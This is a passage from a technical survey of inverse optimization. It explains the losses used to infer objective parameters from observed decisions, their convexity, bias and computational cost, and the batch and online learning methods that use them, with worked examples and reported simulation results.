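The term f₂ has cancelled. For any fixed alternative x, the expression in brackets is a constant plus a linear function of θ. The suboptimality loss is the maximum of these functions over all alternatives, and such a maximum is convex. At any point between two candidates, some alternative x gives the maximum. Because the function for x is a constant plus a linear term, its value at that point is a weighted average of its values at the two candidates. Each of those values is at most the loss at that candidate, so the loss at the point in between is at most the same weighted average of the losses at the two candidates.

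The proof uses known constraints, because the maximum has to run over the same alternatives for every θ. It doesn't need the feasible set or f₁ to be convex, so it also holds for whole-number decisions. In the one-variable example, with a cap of 3 and y = 2, the loss is

- 2 − 2θ for θ ≤ 0;
- ½(θ − 2)² for θ between 0 and 3;
- θ − 2.5 for θ ≥ 3.

The suboptimality loss is 6, 2 and 0 at θ = −2, 0 and 2, which is consistent with convexity. At θ = −1, where the prediction loss is flat, the suboptimality loss has a slope of −2, so the learner can reduce it by increasing θ.

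The variational-inequality loss is convex for a similar reason. If f has the form above, its gradient with respect to the decision is also affine in θ, so the loss is again a maximum of affine functions of θ. For the KKT-residual loss, both residuals are jointly affine in θ and μ, so the sum of their squares is convex in (θ, μ), and minimizing over μ leaves a convex function of θ.

### The connection with Fenchel–Young losses

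Machine learning researchers arrived at the same loss from a different direction. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, start from a rule that predicts the x with the highest value of θᵀx − Ω(x), where θ is a list of scores. The function Ω describes which outputs are allowed and how strongly to penalize each of them. They then construct a loss to match the rule:

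L(θ; y) = max over x of [θᵀx − Ω(x)] + Ω(y) − θᵀy.

*Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2018) also writes its loss L as the value of Ω(x) − θᵀx at the observed output y minus its value at the predicted output, which is the form of a suboptimality loss. If Ω(x) is ½x² for x between 0 and u and infinite elsewhere, L is the suboptimality loss in the one-variable example. Without the limits 0 and u, L would be ½(θ − y)², half the squared error of ordinary regression. With a different Ω, L becomes the logistic loss, which is common in classification.

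Sakaue and colleagues prove the connection for linear objectives, where Ω is zero on the feasible set and infinite elsewhere. By the general theory, the loss is then convex and is never negative for a feasible y. If the decision maker maximizes θᵀx, the slope of the loss, or one of its slopes where it has a kink, is the predicted decision minus the observed one. (The sign is reversed if they minimize it.) So if a shopper buys more of a product than the learner predicted, a step against the slope increases the estimated utility of that product. Bärmann and colleagues had proved the same properties assuming that the decision maker's choices are optimal, but the new derivation requires only that they be feasible.

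However, the suboptimality loss can be negative when the observed decision is infeasible. Suppose the cap is 1, the person takes 1, and a faulty meter records 2. For θ of 1 or more, the loss is (2 − 2θ) − (½ − θ) = 1.5 − θ. This is negative for θ above 1.5 and decreases without limit as θ grows, so a learner that minimizes it would choose the largest θ available. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, suggest replacing negative losses with zero, which keeps the loss convex. In this example, every θ above 1.5 would have zero loss, so the faulty reading no longer pushes the estimate towards extreme values.

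### What a small suboptimality loss implies about predictions

A learner that wants good predictions but minimizes the suboptimality loss needs some link between the two. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues provide one for strongly convex objectives. If f is γ-strongly convex in the decision and y is feasible, then

ℓ_VI(θ) ≥ ℓ_sub(θ) ≥ (γ/2) ℓ_pred(θ).

To prove the inequality on the right, let x be the predicted decision. Strong convexity gives

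f(y, u, θ) − f(x, u, θ) ≥ ∇f(x, u, θ)ᵀ(y − x) + (γ/2)‖y − x‖².

Since x is optimal under θ, moving from x towards y cannot initially decrease the objective, so the first term on the right is at least zero. Dropping it gives the bound. The inequality on the left needs only ordinary convexity, because the gain predicted by the slope at y is at least as large as the person's actual gain from moving to any other decision.

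In the one-variable example γ = 1, so the suboptimality loss should be at least half the prediction loss. The three quantities are 6, 4 and 2 at θ = −1, and 2, 1.5 and 0.5 at θ = 4. At θ = 1 they are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The suboptimality loss there equals half the prediction loss, so the bound on the prediction loss cannot be improved in general.

For a linear objective, γ = 0, so the bound does not limit the prediction loss. In the cook example from the previous section, suppose the learner estimates the costs of the two foods as (1.5, 3.01). The cook's basket of (1.6, 1.2) then costs 6.012, while the cheapest basket, (4, 0), costs 6. The suboptimality loss is only 0.012, but the prediction loss is 2.4² + 1.2² = 7.2.

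Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compare the choice of loss to the one in classification, where researchers care about the number of errors but minimize the hinge loss, a convex substitute that is easier to minimize. Minimizing the prediction loss is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, some convex substitutes for it lead to biased estimates when the data are noisy.

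### A linear loss for online learning

An online learner would like to keep both the suboptimality loss and the estimate loss small, but it cannot compute the second. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan get around this with what they call the simple loss. At round t, the learner has the estimate θ_t and predicts x_t = x(u_t, θ_t). After it observes y_t, the simple loss of any candidate θ is

ℓ_sim(θ) = (θ − θ_true)ᵀ(c(y_t) − c(x_t)).

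The simple loss is linear in θ because the prediction x_t stays fixed as θ varies. Its value depends on θ_true, but its gradient, c(y_t) − c(x_t), does not, so a gradient-based method can minimize the loss without computing its value.

Suppose the learner's current estimate θ_t is 1, the cap is 3 and the person takes 2. The prediction is 1, so the simple loss is (θ − 2)(−2 + 1) = 2 − θ. At θ = θ_t it equals 1, the sum of the suboptimality loss (0.5) and the estimate loss (0.5). These two losses always add up to the simple loss at θ = θ_t, but not at other values of θ. At θ = 4, for example, the simple loss is −2, while the other two add up to 2.

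The Fenchel–Young view helps explain where the simple loss comes from. Its gradient is also a subgradient of the suboptimality loss at θ_t, so the simple loss is a tangent to the suboptimality loss, shifted vertically to be zero at θ_true. In the example, the tangent to ½(θ − 2)² at θ = 1 has slope −1, as does 2 − θ.

This gives a guarantee for both losses. The simple loss is zero at θ_true in every round, so the best fixed θ has a total simple loss of zero or less. The learner's regret in simple loss is therefore at least its total simple loss, which is the sum of its suboptimality and estimate losses. If all the observed decisions are optimal, neither loss can be negative, so a small regret means that both are small. If the objective is also strongly convex, the bound from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extends the guarantee to the prediction loss.

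### Estimates well inside the cone

With a linear objective, minimizing the suboptimality loss can still produce zero costs or costs on the edge of the cone, the two poor estimates described in the previous section. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues address both problems.

Suppose first that the data are consistent, meaning that some nonzero θ explains every decision. The incenter estimate is the direction in the cone of all such θ that makes the largest angle with the nearest edge. For the cook's first purchase, the cone lies between the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The incenter is halfway between them and has a cost ratio c₂/c₁ of about 0.87. Under these costs the cook's basket is the only optimal one, and it remains so if the costs change slightly.

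An earlier proposal, the circumcenter, minimizes the largest angle to any vector in the cone. With two foods it is the same as the incenter, but with three or more it can differ. The circumcenter guards against the worst possible true costs, while the incenter guards against small errors in the data, since each observed decision helps to determine where the edges are. The researchers prove that the circumcenter is hard to compute: even finding the largest angle for one given θ is NP-hard. When the cone has an interior, they find the incenter by solving a convex problem:

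minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θᵀ(x − yᵢ) ≥ ‖x − yᵢ‖ for every observation i and every feasible alternative x.

Each alternative must cost more than the observed decision by at least the distance between the two decisions. Setting all costs to zero would violate this condition, so no separate normalization is needed. The solution points in the direction of the incenter.

With inconsistent data no θ satisfies all the constraints, so the learner penalizes violations instead. This leads to the augmented suboptimality loss:

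ℓ_aug(θ) = max over feasible x of [ f(y, u, θ) − f(x, u, θ) + d(y, x) ],

where d is a distance that the learner chooses. Setting d to zero gives back the ordinary suboptimality loss. If f is linear in θ, the new loss is still a maximum of linear functions plus constants, so it is still convex. Zero costs now incur a loss equal to the distance from y to the farthest alternative. The learner minimizes the average loss plus a small penalty on the size of θ.

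The added distance also ensures that the augmented loss is at least d(y, x(u, θ)), because the predicted decision x(u, θ) is one of the alternatives in the maximum and is at least as good as y under θ. If d is the squared distance, the augmented loss is therefore never smaller than the prediction loss, even for linear objectives, where γ = 0.

The true parameter need not have zero augmented loss. In the one-variable example with a cap of 3 and y = 2, if d is the squared distance, the augmented loss is the larger of 6 − 2θ and θ − 1.5. It equals 2 at θ_true = 2 and reaches its minimum of 1 at θ = 2.5, because d grows faster than the person's true loss from moving away from 2, which is half the squared distance. If d is also half the squared distance, the minimum is zero, at θ = 2. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues state a condition of this kind, which requires that for each possible decision,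 some θ makes every alternative worse by at least its distance. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and does not hold in general, but their method performed well in tests where it need not hold.

The tests use simulated experts who make yes-or-no choices to minimize a linear cost. With consistent data, six choices per decision and up to 100 training examples, the incenter clearly beat the circumcenter, an arbitrary vector from the cone and a method that minimizes the prediction loss. On fresh data, it had smaller errors in the costs and decisions, and its decisions had less extra true cost. Two variants that fit elliptical instead of circular cones did about as well. Computing all the results took 98 seconds for the incenter, 915 and 1,345 seconds for the elliptical variants, and 1,323 seconds for the circumcenter.

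In the test with inconsistent data, the expert had ten choices, and random noise was added to the costs before each training decision. The augmented loss and its elliptical variant again gave the best results on all three measures. The augmented loss took 241 seconds, only slightly longer than the ordinary suboptimality loss at 230 seconds and far less than the prediction loss at 6,192. To rule out zero costs, the method based on the ordinary suboptimality loss had to solve 20 linear programs for each fit, two for each component of θ.

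In a third test, each decision combined six yes-or-no choices with six continuous amounts. Including the continuous amounts in the distance d slightly improved the estimates overall, but increased the computing time from 694 to 7,060 seconds.

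## Fitting all the data at once: consistency and computing cost

A batch learner who wants to predict decisions looks for the θ with the smallest average prediction loss over all N observations:

minimize (1/N) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² over θ ∈ Θ and x₁, …, x_N, subject to xᵢ ∈ S(uᵢ, θ) for every i.

Here xᵢ is the learner's estimate of the optimal decision behind the noisy record yᵢ. This is a bilevel program because each xᵢ must solve a forward problem. With 1,000 observations, there are 1,000 inner problems, all sharing the same θ.

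### Binary variables and dual vectors

One way to remove the inner problems is to replace each of them by its KKT conditions. In the one-variable example, where the person minimizes ½x² − θx with x between 0 and the cap u, stationarity is already linear in the unknowns. Complementary slackness is not, because it multiplies an unknown multiplier by an unknown slack, but a binary variable for each constraint can again record whether the constraint binds. With a large constant M, the conditions for observation i become

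xᵢ − θ − μ₁ᵢ + μ₂ᵢ = 0,

0 ≤ μ₁ᵢ ≤ M z₁ᵢ, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ M(1 − z₁ᵢ),

0 ≤ μ₂ᵢ ≤ M z₂ᵢ, 0 ≤ uᵢ − xᵢ ≤ M(1 − z₂ᵢ), with z₁ᵢ, z₂ᵢ ∈ {0, 1}.

If z₂ᵢ = 1, the cap binds and its multiplier can be positive. If z₂ᵢ = 0, the multiplier is zero and the cap can have slack. The constant M must be at least as large as any multiplier or slack that could occur; otherwise, the constraints may exclude the best θ.

This takes one binary variable per constraint per observation. A shopper who chooses among 10 products has 11 constraints: each of the 10 quantities must be nonnegative, and her total spending must stay within her budget. Fitting 1,000 of her decisions therefore takes 11,000 binary variables. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but in bad cases the time still grows exponentially.

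In *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, Gupta and Zhang (2020) use this reformulation for linear objectives. They prefer it to strong duality because duality would multiply the unknown costs by the unknown decisions. Aswani and colleagues use duality anyway because it gives a convex problem once θ is fixed, and one of their two algorithms relies on this.

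The suboptimality loss needs no binary variables. Suppose the forward problem is to minimize θᵀx subject to Aᵢx ≥ bᵢ. By strong duality, the lowest cost under θ equals the largest value of bᵢᵀμᵢ over dual vectors μᵢ ≥ 0 with Aᵢᵀμᵢ = θ. The batch problem is therefore

minimize (1/N) Σᵢ (θᵀyᵢ − bᵢᵀμᵢ) subject to Aᵢᵀμᵢ = θ and μᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and θ ∈ Θ.

Since yᵢ is data, everything here is linear in θ and the μᵢ. If Θ is also described by linear constraints, such as weights that are non-negative and sum to one, this is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But every observation adds its own dual vector. For the shopper, 1,000 decisions require 11,000 multipliers and 10,000 equations. Solvers can handle a linear program of that size, though Li and colleagues point out that the approach becomes computationally demanding as the number of observations and the size of each decision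 grow.

### What NP-hardness implies

Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the prediction loss is NP-hard by showing that any algorithm for it could also find the rank-one tensor of order three closest to a given one in least squares, a problem known to be NP-hard. A tensor of order three is an array of numbers ψ_αβγ with three indices, whereas a matrix has two. It has rank one if every entry is a product a_α b_β c_γ of numbers from three lists a, b and c.

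The proof turns this task into an inverse problem:

1. The hidden parameter θ consists of the three lists a, b and c.
2. The signal u = (α, β, γ) picks one cell of the box, with every cell equally likely.
3. The observed decision y is the number ψ_αβγ in that cell.
4. The forward problem is to minimize (x − a_α b_β c_γ)² over all real numbers x, so the predicted decision is a_α b_β c_γ.

The average prediction loss is then the average squared difference between ψ and the rank-one tensor, so an algorithm that finds the best θ also finds the closest rank-one tensor. The same argument applies to a finite data set that contains each cell once.

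The forward problem in this proof has one variable, no constraints and an obvious solution. Fitting is hard because the unknown numbers multiply one another. The minimum of this forward objective is zero, so the suboptimality loss equals the prediction loss and is just as hard to minimize. The suboptimality loss was convex in the previous section because the objective there was linear in θ, but this objective is not.

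For the same reason, the tensor proof does not cover objectives that are linear in θ. Aswani and colleagues instead point out that when the forward problem is a linear program, the batch problem is a quadratic bilevel program, and such programs are NP-hard in general. They also give easy cases. For example, if the person minimizes x² − 2(θ + u)x without constraints, the predicted decision is θ + u, and the best θ is the average of y − u.

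NP-hardness means that no algorithm can be fast on every instance unless P = NP, but typical data sets may still be easy. It also doesn't rule out fast methods when θ has only one or two components, because the number of unknowns in the hardness proof grows with the size of the tensor. A solver may find a very good θ quickly even if proving that no better one exists would take years.

### Two kinds of consistency

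Would the minimizer of the batch problem be worth having if we could compute it? Write Q(θ) for the expected prediction loss, averaged over signals and noise, and θ̂_N for the estimate from N observations. Aswani and colleagues distinguish two properties:

- risk consistency: Q(θ̂_N) converges in probability to the smallest value of Q(θ) over Θ;
- estimation consistency: θ̂_N converges in probability to θ_true.

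Risk consistency makes sense even if the model is wrong, since it only requires the predictions to become as good as the model allows. Estimation consistency requires both a correct model and the identifiability condition from the section on what decisions can determine.

The theorems assume a convex forward problem whose feasible sets are closed, bounded and have an interior, a closed and bounded candidate set Θ, and decisions with finite variance. Under these assumptions, minimizing the average prediction loss is estimation consistent whenever the identifiability condition holds. The main step of the proof is short. The noise w has mean zero and is independent of the signal and the optimal decision, so the cross term in the squared distance averages to zero, which leaves

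Q(θ) = E‖x(u, θ) − x(u, θ_true)‖² + E‖w‖².

The noise adds the same amount for every θ. The remaining term is zero at θ_true and positive elsewhere, because any other θ predicts different decisions for some signals.

Risk consistency holds if the objective is strictly convex in x. Otherwise a tiny change in θ can make the predicted decision jump, as in the earlier example of minimizing θx between −1 and 1. An estimate can then approach the best θ while its predictions stay poor. Aswani and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows x to miss the optimum and violate the constraints by up to a small fixed ε. Predictions from this larger set of decisions become as good as possible, but a larger set is also easier to fit. They do not establish how fast any of these estimates converge.

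### Grid search and smoothing

Aswani and colleagues' enumeration algorithm avoids the hard problem by trying a grid of values for θ. With θ fixed, finding the decisions that best fit the data is a convex problem. The algorithm solves this problem for each value and keeps the θ with the lowest average loss. The consistency results apply to these estimates if the grid is fine enough. However, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A range from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 has 201 values, so five such parameters have about 330 billion combinations. Aswani and colleagues recommend the algorithm for at most four or five parameters.

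Their semiparametric algorithm can handle more. It first replaces each observed decision with a weighted average of decisions made under similar signals, which cancels much of the noise. It then minimizes the suboptimality of these smoothed decisions, which is a convex problem if the constraints are known and the objective is affine in θ. The algorithm is also estimation consistent, under extra assumptions about smoothness and the distribution of the signals.

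The averaging slows learning because it needs many observations with similar signals. Aswani and colleagues' bound on the largest error in the smoothed decisions shrinks like N^(−1/(18m)), where m is the number of components in the signal. Even with m = 1, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ ≈ 262,000 times as much data. It is only an upper bound, and the algorithm did much better in their simulations.

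They compared both algorithms with the KKT-residual method of Keshavarz and colleagues and a variational-inequality method from Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2015). The noise had a standard deviation of 1, although the decisions could only range from −1 to 1 in the first test below and from 0 to 1 in the others. The results are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Test and measure | Method | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
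|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct linear model, one parameter: error in θ | Enumeration | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| | KKT-residual | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
| | Variational-inequality | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| Wrong quadratic model, one parameter: excess prediction error | Enumeration | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| | KKT-residual | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| | Variational-inequality | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
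| Wrong quadratic model, ten parameters: excess prediction error | Semiparametric | 0.418 | 0.247 | 0.066 |
| | KKT-residual | 0.365 | 0.454 | 0.521 |
| | Variational-inequality | 0.347 | 0.252 | 0.260 |

The excess prediction error is the part of the error that noise does not explain. With 1,000 decisions, the consistent methods predict best in every test, but with 10 decisions and a wrong model, the KKT-residual method predicts better than both. Consistency describes what happens as the data grow, so a learner with a few dozen observations may do as well with a method that needs less computation. In the last test, the KKT-residual method's predictions get worse with more data.

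A larger simulation had a logarithmic objective, an exponential constraint that changed with the signal, and up to 100 parameters. With 1,000 observations and 100 parameters, the semiparametric algorithm estimated θ with an error of 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the variational-inequality method and 17.8 for the KKT-residual method. Its excess prediction error was 5.9, compared with 48 and 302, respectively.

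The researchers tested the methods on real data from one thermostat in a Berkeley campus building whose occupants could change the temperature setting. They fitted the two-parameter thermostat model from the section on identifiability using at most 1,000 records and tested it on 14,500 others. With 1,000 records, enumeration had a mean squared error of 1.31, while the other two methods had 2.22 and 2.21. These correspond to typical errors of about 1.1°F for enumeration and 1.5°F for the others. With only 10 records, enumeration's mean squared error was already 1.37. The comparison covers only inverse optimization methods, so it doesn't show whether ordinary regression on the outside temperature would have predicted the settings just as well.

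### Why some convex methods converge to the wrong value

The KKT-residual and variational-inequality methods both measure how far an observed decision is from satisfying an optimality condition. The same noise in a decision can cause a large violation in one place and a small one in another, so errors that cancel in the decisions don't cancel in the loss.

Take the one-variable example with a cap of 3 and θ_true = 2, and suppose the record is 1.5 or 2.5 with equal odds. The variational-inequality loss is the slope at the record times the distance the person could still move in the improving direction. For θ between 1.5 and 2.5, the two losses are

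- 1.5(θ − 1.5) for the record of 1.5, which is 1.5 below the cap;
- 2.5(2.5 − θ) for the record of 2.5, which is 2.5 above zero.

Their average is ½(4 − θ), which falls as θ rises to 2.5. Above 2.5, the average rises with a slope of 1. The expected loss is therefore smallest at θ = 2.5, where it is 0.75, compared with 1 at θ = 2. The high record has more influence only because it has more room below it than the low record has above it. More data cannot help, since the average loss converges to this same function.

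Other versions of the loss change the size of the error without removing it. If we square the loss for each observation, as Aswani and colleagues do in their analysis, the minimum is at about 2.24. The KKT-residual loss has its minimum at about 2.05.

The bias can be much larger when a constraint binds. In Aswani and colleagues' counterexample, a person minimizes x² − (θ + u)x with x between 0 and 10, and θ_true = 10. The signal u is 0 or 20 and the noise is −1 or +1, each with equal odds. When u = 20, the person chooses the maximum of 10, so the records are 9 and 11. Every candidate θ from 0 to 10 predicts a decision of 10 in this case, so these records contain no information about θ and the prediction loss is flat. But a record of 9 is below the limit, so the KKT-residual loss treats it largely as an unconstrained choice, which would require θ = −2. The KKT-residual estimate therefore converges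 to 6.59. The squared variational-inequality estimate converges to 9.84, which is closer because x can rise by only 1 from a record of 9.

### When the suboptimality loss avoids the bias

Aswani and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to measuring suboptimality instead of distance between decisions. This is too broad, because the suboptimality loss itself has no such bias in one important case. Suppose the person minimizes h(x, u) − θᵀx over a known feasible set, where h is a known strictly convex function, and the noise has mean zero for every signal. The loss is

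ℓ_sub(θ) = h(y, u) − θᵀy − min over feasible x of [h(x, u) − θᵀx].

Its gradient, by a formula that Li and colleagues use for their own method, is the predicted decision minus the observed one, x(u, θ) − y. The observed decision is x(u, θ_true) + w, and w averages to zero, so the gradient of the expected loss is

E[x(u, θ) − x(u, θ_true)].

This vanishes at θ = θ_true, and the loss is convex, so θ_true minimizes the expected loss. The noise only adds a constant to the expected loss, because y enters through h(y, u), which does not depend on θ, and through θᵀy, where the noise averages out. So if θ_true is the only candidate that predicts the right decisions, it is also the only minimizer.

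With the cap of 3 and records of 1.5 and 2.5, the loss for θ between 0 and 3 is ½(θ − y)². Its average is ½(θ − 2)² + 1/8, which is smallest at 2. In Aswani and colleagues' counterexample, the average gradient is zero when u = 20 and θ/2 − 5 when u = 0, so the minimum is at the true value of 10.

Each of the assumptions matters. Suppose θ multiplies a curved function of the decision. For example, the person minimizes ½θx² − 2x with x capped at 3, and θ_true = 1. The optimal decision is again 2, but the loss now depends on the average of y², which is 4.25 instead of 4. The expected loss is smallest at θ ≈ 0.97 instead of the true value of 1.

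The noise also doesn't average to zero if errors can go only one way. For example, a person with a cap of 1 may sometimes take 0.5 by mistake but can never take 1.5. If half their decisions are 0.5, half are 1, and the cap never changes, minimizing either the suboptimality loss or the prediction loss gives θ = 0.75, even if θ_true is 2.

Setting negative losses to zero, which the previous section described as protection against faulty readings, can bring the bias back. Suppose the true θ is 2, the cap is 1, the person takes 1, and the meter shows 0 or 2 with equal probability. The ordinary suboptimality loss averages ½ for every θ of 1 or more, so it correctly keeps all of these values as candidates. With negative losses set to zero, the average rises once θ exceeds 1.5, which rules out the true value.

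For a linear objective, where h = 0, both θ_true and θ = 0 minimize the expected loss, so the learner still needs a normalization.

### A smoothed forward problem

Li and colleagues (2025) use the suboptimality loss without dual vectors. For a person who maximizes a linear objective, they subtract a small multiple λ of a strongly convex function, such as ½‖x‖², from that objective. The smoothed problem has exactly one solution, x_λ(u, θ), which changes continuously with θ. Its suboptimality loss is a Fenchel–Young loss, and for the simplest linear objective, θᵀx, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is x_λ(u, θ) − y. The learner can fit θ by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it solves the forward problems for a small random batch of observations and moves θ against the average gradient.

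The choice of λ involves a trade-off. Li and colleagues show that the decision error of any θ is at most

2E‖x_λ(u, θ) − x(u, θ)‖² + (4/λ) × (expected loss at θ − smallest possible expected loss).

A small λ reduces the distortion in the first term but magnifies any remaining fitting error in the second. The researchers derive an explicit bound for finite data only when the feasible set is a ball, and they acknowledge that one of their assumptions about the candidate set could be strong.

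In a simulation with a linear objective and 1,000 noisy decisions, the new method had a parameter error of 0.38, compared with 2.59 for the semiparametric algorithm, 4.56 for the variational-inequality method and 4.96 for the KKT-residual method. The decision errors were closer together, at 1.33 for the new method and 1.60 for the variational-inequality method. In another simulation, the three older methods all returned parameters close to zero. The variational-inequality estimates happened to have the right signs, so they still led to perfect decisions, while the other two methods failed completely.

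Li and colleagues also used two years of Uber travel times between 45 neighbourhoods of downtown Los Angeles. The task was to predict the shortest path from weather and other conditions, which meant estimating 1,116 numbers. Their method took 11 seconds, and its paths were on average 0.84% slower than the best ones. The strongest competitor, a method designed for noise-free linear programs, took 1,218 seconds, and its paths were 3.26% slower. The variational-inequality method took 256 seconds, and its paths were 30% slower. However, a solver computed the "observed" paths from the recorded travel times, so the test uses real traffic data but not real drivers' choices.

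In papers from 2026 on the batch setting, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi use Bayesian inference to estimate how uncertain θ is, and Kitaoka bounds the number of steps needed to find weights that explain every decision exactly.

### Fitting for the worst plausible distribution

A θ that fits the past data closely may still predict badly, especially when the data are few or noisy. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues address this with distributionally robust optimization. Instead of minimizing the loss on the observed data, the learner considers every distribution of signals and decisions that is close to the data, and picks the θ whose loss is lowest under the worst of them:

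minimize over θ ∈ Θ the maximum of ρ_P(ℓ(θ)) over all distributions P within distance ε of the data.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The risk measure ρ_P can be the average loss under P or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

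If the radius ε is large enough, the set contains the true distribution of noise-free signals and decisions with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The worst-case loss that the learner minimized is then an upper bound on the risk for future decisions, with the same probability. The required radius has one part for the distance between the noisy and noise-free distributions and another for sampling error. The learner must be able to bound the first part in advance, and it does not shrink with more data. The sampling part does shrink, but slowly when there are many variables. For a shopper with 10 prices and 10 quantities, the sampling part falls like N^(−1/20) under the simplest Wasserstein distance, so halving it takes about a million times as much data. A learner who uses the theoretical radius will therefore get a very cautious bound.

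The amount of computation depends on the loss and the candidate objectives. With the suboptimality loss, conditional value-at-risk and linear objectives, the robust problem is equivalent to a convex program. For quadratic objectives, the researchers give a conservative convex approximation. The prediction loss remains intractable, but if every candidate objective is γ-strongly convex, multiplying the bound on the suboptimality loss by 2/γ gives a bound on the prediction loss. In their numerical tests, the robust method often did better on new data than the variational-inequality method and the method that minimizes the prediction loss.

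### Solving large problems in pieces

Gupta and Zhang keep the binary variables but reduce how often the solver handles them all at once. They also change what the learner fits, because the prediction loss can be misleading for linear objectives. The cook's purchase of (1.6, 1.2), for example, is optimal for any cost ratio c₂/c₁ between 1/3 and 2. If someone misrecords it as (2, 1), the record lies on the edge of the feasible region between (1.6, 1.2) and (4, 0), where x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. A ratio of exactly 2 makes every point on that edge optimal, so it fits the record perfectly, and the learner would discard all the other ratios.

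To avoid this, Gupta and Zhang allow predictions only at corners of the feasible region. The corner nearest to (2, 1) is (1.6, 1.2), which restores the full range of ratios. From that range, the learner picks the costs closest to a prior guess. The method relies on finding the right corner, so it works best with several noisy observations for each signal.

Their decomposition algorithm processes the signals one at a time:

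1. Find the corner that best fits the observations for the new signal alone.
2. Check whether some nonzero cost vector makes this corner and all the earlier ones optimal.
3. If so, keep the corner and go on to the next signal.
4. If not, solve the joint problem for all signals so far, starting from the previous solution.

Step 3 does not sacrifice optimality. The total of the separate losses cannot exceed the best joint loss, so any common cost vector that achieves that total is optimal. The check in step 2 takes little computation because its number of binary variables does not grow with the data.

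Gupta and Zhang simulated shoppers with linear utility who chose among 25, 50 or 100 products at 100 different price settings. They allowed each problem two hours on 24 processor cores. Solving the joint problem directly succeeded in 148 of 180 cases, and the decomposition in 175. The direct approach was faster on the easiest problems. With 25 products and little noise, it took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 277 for the decomposition. With 50 products, the most noise and 20 observations per price setting, the decomposition was faster, with a median of 817 seconds compared with 2,707. With 100 products under the same conditions, the direct approach solved none of the ten cases, while the decomposition solved eight, with a median of 1,656 seconds.

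More observations per price setting often made the problem easier, despite adding data to fit. In that hardest case, going from 20 to 250 observations per setting reduced the typical number of joint problems from 12 to 4.5, because the nearest corner was more often the right one.

They also simulated planners at a petrochemical site with 38 processes and 28 chemicals, where the learner had to infer the production costs. The direct approach found no feasible solution within four hours for any of three problem sizes, while the decomposition solved all three in under ten minutes.

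Choosing the signals also reduces the number of observations needed. Many purchases leave the range of possible costs unchanged, as the cook's second purchase would have done if nothing but the required amounts had changed. Gupta and Zhang's adaptive sampling draws a cost vector from the current range and uses it to predict which constraints would bind under several randomly chosen signals. It then picks the signal that is likely to rule out the most distant part of the range. For the simulated shoppers, fewer than 50 price settings chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 100 random ones. The smallest version of the petrochemical problem took about 52 settings. The method requires control over the signals, which a retailer who sets prices may have, but someone studying how a homeowner responds to the weather does not.

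## Learning from one decision at a time: regret and gradient methods

An online learner keeps a single estimate and corrects it after each decision, whereas the batch methods of the previous section keep every observation and solve a problem that grows with the data. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, give the example of a medical resident who watches an attending physician. For each patient, the resident proposes a treatment and then sees which one the physician picks, but is never told the physician's reasons or how bad the proposal was.

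In round t, the learner sees the signal u_t, solves the forward problem with its current estimate θ_t, and recommends the solution x_t. It then sees the expert's choice y_t and computes θ_{t+1}.

The signals may be independent draws from a fixed distribution, or they may come from an opponent who knows θ_t and picks the options that are hardest for the learner. Shops and hospitals rarely face such an opponent, but prices follow seasons and patients arrive in waves. A guarantee that holds against an opponent is useful in these settings because it requires no model of the signals.

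For a loss ℓ_t, such as the suboptimality loss on the pair (u_t, y_t), the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ ∈ Θ of Σ_t ℓ_t(θ).

The second term is the total loss of the batch solution, which uses all T observations at once. Regret is therefore the extra loss from having to choose an estimate before seeing the data. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

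### What low regret leaves open

Papers on linear objectives also use "regret" for the cumulative shortfall, which is the total true utility lost by following the recommendations instead of the expert's choices. If every observed decision is optimal, the cumulative shortfall equals the regret in estimate loss, because θ_true has an estimate loss of zero in every round and no θ can do better. With noisy data, low regret means only that the learner did about as well as the best fixed θ, which may fit badly. Suppose the one-variable person from earlier sections has a cap of 3, and the records alternate between 1.5 and 2.5. The best fixed estimate, θ = 2, has an average suboptimality loss of 1/8, so a learner with vanishing average regret also ends up with an average loss of about 1/8.

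Low regret also doesn't guarantee a small parameter error. If the same person has θ_true = 2 and a cap of 1 every day, they always take 1. The learner starts at θ = 0 and each day adds half the difference between the amount taken and the amount it predicted, so its estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Over infinitely many days, the suboptimality losses add up to 2/3 and the shortfalls to 8/3, while θ_true has no loss. Average regret therefore goes to zero for both losses, but the estimate never passes 1. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan point out that none of their regret bounds implies that the estimates approach θ_true.

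### Moving the estimate by the difference in decisions

Bärmann and colleagues presented what they believe was the first online-learning method for inverse optimization in 2017, and later expanded it in a full version. Their expert maximizes θ_trueᵀx over a set of options that the learner can also see. After each round, the learner computes

θ_{t+1} = the point of Θ nearest to θ_t + η(y_t − x_t),

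where η > 0 is the step size and Θ is a convex set known to contain θ_true.

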